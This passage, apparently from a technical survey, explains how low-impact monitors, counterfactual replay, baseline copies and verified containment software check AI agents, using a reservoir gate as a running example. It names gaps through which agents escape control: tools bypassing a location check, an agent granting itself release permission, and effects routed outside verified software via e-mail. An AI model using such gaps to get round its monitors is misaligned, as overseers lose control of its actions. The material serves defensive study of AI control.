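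The researchers ran 1,562 ordinary attempts and saved the state of the simulator and the robot's control policy every 8 or 10 steps. They started 128,340 branches from 10,083 of these saved states. The robot continued as before in some branches and first carried out a fixed recovery manoeuvre in others, which included pausing, releasing an object if the gripper was closed, and pulling back. Small random disturbances affected the arm, so the researchers ran several branches of each kind from every state.

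The main comparison covers 66 failed attempts by one of the models. The researchers called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. Only 14 of the failed attempts contained a recoverable state when the robot simply continued, compared with 33 when it used the recovery manoeuvre and 34 when either option counted. But when the researchers weakened the model with strong disturbances, the manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

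Even a good alarm can trigger a harmful response. If every alarm restarts the task, a monitor that catches every failure could interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts before the restarts did more harm than good. One real monitor interrupted 7.25% of them, above its break-even rate of 1.01%. These numbers depend on the costs that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed, and all the failures in their simulation were timeouts. The response matters at the reservoir too, because if the monitor correctly reports a violation and the gate suddenly returns to the standard setting, that movement has its own impact.

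All 3,000 exact replays in the study reproduced the robot's recorded joint movements without deviation. But in tasks with sensor noise, a stricter test without disturbances revealed a mismatch in what the restored robot observed. The researchers corrected the software and repeated the affected branches. An operator should therefore test every part of the state that can affect the comparison, including each program's input.

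A simulator also lets the operator choose between the two questions about chance. Runs with fresh random disturbances show what tends to happen from a given state. To find out what would have happened this time, the operator can save the state of the random number generator and use it in both branches. This works only if both branches use the same random numbers for the same events. If the agent's branch draws one extra number, every later event may get a different number than it does in the baseline branch.

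### Replaying the original action as a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures the effect of changing a single action in a simulated retail office, where AI agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. The office is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, but the agents are random.

When an agent fails a task, another AI model reads the record and proposes a different action at one step. The software repeats all earlier actions to restore the state before that step, checking every response byte for byte. It then carries out the proposed action and lets the same agent finish the task five times.

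The agent might have succeeded on a second try without any correction. Canale and Soulis therefore restore the same state again, replay the agent's original action as a placebo, and let the agent finish another five times. The score is the success rate after the new action minus the success rate after the placebo.

All the original runs had failed, but when the original action was replayed at randomly chosen steps, the agents succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. Without this placebo control, an intervention that changed nothing would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures. In one case, a model proposed a different refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times. With the original refund, it succeeded three times out of five, so the proposed action lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points.

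On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, but no difference between any two models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Four models also had to intervene during the run, before an irreversible action and without knowing whether the agent would fail. One model's effect fell from 45.2 points when correcting failures afterwards to 30.6 points when intervening during the run, while the other three showed no significant change.

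The corresponding control for a low-impact monitor is a second idle copy. Suppose the agent's copy of the file server differs from one idle copy in 12 files and from another in 8, because background programs finished in a different order. Both idle copies are true baseline runs, so together they under-approximate the set of possible baseline runs. The difference of 12 files violates form A, and the difference of 8 satisfies form B. A single idle copy is enough for every verdict only if the default and the outside inputs determine one baseline run.

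Canale and Soulis expect their method to work with containers, databases and virtual machines, but they haven't demonstrated this. Their simulated office stores its entire state in one data structure, which makes it much easier to restore than most real systems.

### What a copy leaves out

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks the actions of AI agents planning medical evacuations and supply transports in a simulated world. The software applies each proposed action to a shadow copy of the simulation, checks the result against rules about places, timing and content, and then undoes the action. It changes the main simulation only if the action passes.

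The shadow copy shows only the result of the proposed action. No copy shows the result of doing nothing, so the rules apply to one run at a time and don't amount to a low-impact requirement. An idle copy would be easy to add because the whole world is simulated. Kekatos and colleagues point out that this advantage is lost when someone attaches the monitor to a deployed system. The software can undo a flight across the front line only in simulation.

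A copy also can't include people outside the system. If the agent on the file server e-mails a customer, the operator can't copy the customer into each branch. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) gives rules for claims about such an alternative branch. Only effects on things the claim is about matter. A delivered message or a payment that can't be taken back blocks the claim if it has such an effect. If the effect can be reversed, the claim depends on the reversal succeeding.

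The customer replied because of the agent's e-mail, so delivering the reply to the idle copy too would repeat the mistake of copying the farmers' pumping from the log. The comparison is exact only until someone outside reacts to a difference between the branches. After that, the operator needs a model of how that person would have behaved in the baseline run.

Shared services cause similar problems. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a checkpoint includes the agent's own processes and messages but not the state of external providers. If both branches order from the same real warehouse, one may take the last item and change what happens in the other. The operator could instead feed recorded replies to the idle copy, but the record covers only requests made in the action run. If the idle copy orders something else, nobody knows how the warehouse would have replied.

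A system with physical effects can't be copied exactly. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes how a field study can still branch if researchers first build a digital representation of the observed state. For the reservoir, this means relying on the baseline simulation again, with all its model error. Even for a purely digital branch, the paper requires researchers to declare their assumptions about control and randomisation, because branching alone doesn't prove what caused a difference.

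Finally, the snapshot may miss some randomness. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) includes random number streams and open connections to files and services in the state to be restored. AI models hosted by a provider can also give different answers to the same input at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), this happens partly because rounding depends on how many requests the provider processes together. The paper therefore reports how often replayed actions match the originals. A local model with a fixed random seed, processing one request at a time, replayed exactly.

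If the default is to leave the AI agent idle, this source of randomness affects the baseline only when other AI agents work on the same server, since they keep running in both branches.

Repeating the branches reduces random error. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) tested this while training coding agents, replacing some replayed outputs with outputs from other reruns. The agents solved 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more of the test problems with two replays per comparison than with one. But averaging generally can't remove a systematic error. For example, if every restored server starts without a lock that protected certain files, every idle copy will contain the same error, however many are run.

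### Comparison groups chosen by lot

When no copy is possible, the operator can compare different units. Suppose a river authority operates 40 gates and draws lots to decide which 20 the AI system will control. The other 20 stay at the standard setting. The difference between the two groups' average levels estimates the average effect of the AI system. Like the daily coin toss, this method can't show whether any one gate stayed within the 10 cm limit.

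Detecting a change in the risk of a rare event can also take a very long time. If the AI system raises the daily probability of a bank collapse from 0.30 to 0.35, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 1,400 independent days with the system and another 1,400 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At a single site, that would take nearly eight years. Smaller risks would take even longer to compare.

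The estimate is biased if one unit affects another, which statisticians call interference. Suppose the water level at every gate would be 200 cm if all 40 gates were at the standard setting. The AI system holds back water, which lowers the river by 12 cm at its own gates and by 8 cm at the comparison gates further downstream. The groups then average 188 and 192 cm, a difference of only 4 cm, although the impact at the AI system's gates is 12 cm.

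Interference can also make an impact seem larger. If the AI system's gates gain 6 cm by taking water from the comparison gates, which lose 6 cm, the groups differ by 12 cm even though every gate is within 10 cm of its baseline.

The authority could reduce this bias by drawing lots for whole river basins, so that water doesn't flow between the groups. But if the 40 gates are in 10 basins, there are only 10 independent units, and the random error would be about twice as large, assuming that basin averages vary as much as the levels at individual gates did. The groups could also still affect each other through a shared electricity market or farmers who move their pumps.

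### Rules for the recorded run

A monitor needs no baseline run if it can check a trace property that guarantees low impact. An absolute limit on the water level can guarantee low impact if the baseline is known to lie within a narrow range, but a limit on how far the level moves from where it started can't.

A limit on the gate's movements can work without a known range. For simplicity, we again treat the downstream level as the river's whole state. Suppose engineers have established two facts about one hour in any expected weather:

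- Each percentage point by which the gate opening differs from the standard setting changes the next level by at most 0.5 cm.
- If two runs have the same weather and the standard setting, any difference between their levels shrinks to at most 90% of its size.

The second fact means that L, the river's sensitivity to its starting level, is at most 0.9. As with the restarted baseline, the total impact after an hour is at most the impact of that hour's action plus L times the previous total. If aₜ is the difference between the gate opening and the standard setting in percentage points, the action's impact is at most 0.5 · |aₜ| cm. The monitor can therefore calculate an upper bound D on the total impact from the gate's movements alone. It starts with D₀ = 0 and uses

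Dₜ₊₁ = 0.5 · |aₜ| + 0.9 · Dₜ.

The substitute is sound because, if both facts hold and D is at most 10 cm after every hour, the impact was also at most 10 cm after every hour.

The calculation doesn't simulate the baseline level, so errors in predicting it can't accumulate. The bound still depends on the baseline run, because the 90% figure has to hold at the unknown baseline level. But as long as D stays within the limit, that level is within 10 cm of the recorded one, so the engineers only need to know how the river behaves near the recorded levels.

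### Permitted actions computed in advance

The AI system can use the same formula to find out which movements are allowed before it acts. The next value of D stays within 10 cm if |aₜ| is at most 20 − 1.8 · Dₜ:

| Bound D on the impact so far | Largest permitted difference from the standard setting |
|---|---|
| 0 cm | 20 percentage points |
| 5 cm | 11 percentage points |
| 8 cm | 5.6 percentage points |
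| 10 cm | 2 percentage points |

A permitted action must also leave a safe way to continue. Suppose differences between levels grow by 5% every hour instead of shrinking. Moving the gate 20 points in the first hour would bring D to 10 cm, which is still allowed, but an hour later D would be 10.5 cm even if the gate returned to the standard setting. To stay within the limit for 24 hours, the first movement must be at most about 6.5 points.

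For a more complex system, engineers can run two copies of a model side by side, one with the possible actions of the AI system and the other with the default. They work backwards from the end of the day to find the actions that keep every possible pair of states within the tolerance. The baseline state is never observed, so an action is permitted only if it is safe for every baseline state compatible with the record. The monitor then looks up the permitted actions instead of simulating a baseline run. The engineers do this analysis before they know the day's weather, so they have to account for all the weather the specification covers.

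These rules can forbid harmless actions. If the gate always stays within 2 percentage points of the standard setting, D also stays below 10 cm in the shrinking case. But this simpler rule would forbid moving the gate by 10 points for a single hour, which changes the level by at most 5 cm.

A monitor that tracks D allows that movement but still refuses some harmless sequences. Suppose the AI system opens the gate 10 points more than the standard for an hour, then 10 points less, then 10 points more again. D would be 5, 9.5 and 13.55 cm, so the monitor refuses the third movement. But if the river responds at exactly the assumed rates, the effects partly cancel, and the actual impacts are +5, −0.5 and +4.55 cm. Breaking the rule therefore doesn't prove that the low-impact requirement was violated, so the monitor can only give the verdict "satisfied" or no verdict.

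Kekatos and colleagues measured how much harmless or useful activity such refusals can prevent. In their military scenarios, a simple rule that checked each action without considering earlier ones blocked a third of the harmless test runs, yet two thirds of the attacks still succeeded. Their full monitor, in its stricter setting, stopped all the attacks and blocked no harmless runs, although the researchers had designed these tests themselves. In 400 further simulated missions, enforcement reduced the share with a violation from 77% to zero, but it also reduced the share of successful deliveries from 100% to 85%. The researchers attribute the lost deliveries to missions in which no permitted destination was reachable, so better monitoring couldn't have saved them without a change to the rules.

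### Enforcing the rule on every action

The implication only helps if the AI system can't get around the check. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves this kind of guarantee for the software between an AI model and the outside world. The AI model may issue any typed action, which is a command of a fixed form, such as "read this file". The proof has to show that the software produces only permitted effects, whatever sequence of commands it receives, so it requires no assumption about the AI model's goals or abilities.

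The method was applied to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents, with an interface of four action types. The program verifier Dafny checked the proofs. The verified software lets an agent read files only in its workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

The guarantee covers rules about the state before an action, the action itself, its immediate effect and the state afterwards. It doesn't cover whether a text is truthful, for example. It also doesn't cover a low-impact requirement, because the baseline level isn't part of the state. It can cover the limit on D, because the software can store D and update it with every gate command. A proof could then establish that no sequence of commands brings D above 10 cm, but whether the river stays within 10 cm of its baseline would still depend on the engineers' two facts.

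Every effect of the AI system also has to pass through the verified software, a condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the AI system can e-mail the dam keeper and ask them to open another gate, D doesn't include the result. A command that can run any program makes the guarantee almost worthless, because the software can't restrict what that program does.

Kekatos and colleagues found such gaps in their own system. Three tools could place a confidential record somewhere without passing the location check, and the agent could grant itself permission to release a record. They closed the first gap by testing every tool that can place records, and the second by making the monitor accept permissions only from someone other than the agent.

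For the reservoir, the operator should monitor the assumptions along with D. The gate's position sensor has to agree with the commands, and the weather has to stay within the range the engineers considered. Conformance monitoring can reveal an hour in which the river responded more strongly than they assumed. If any of these checks fails, the operator should withdraw the verdict "satisfied" but not report a violation, because the impact may still have been small.

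A proof can also succeed without showing that the agent is safe. Moon and Varshney used language models to write specifications from a template, and in one test the template had no field for the agent's most important effects. A version of their process with access to the program code left a related field unused, so the safety condition about that field was always true. The specification passed all their quality checks and the final proof. The same would happen at the reservoir if the software never updated D after a gate movement. D would stay at zero, so the proof that it never exceeds 10 cm would be correct.
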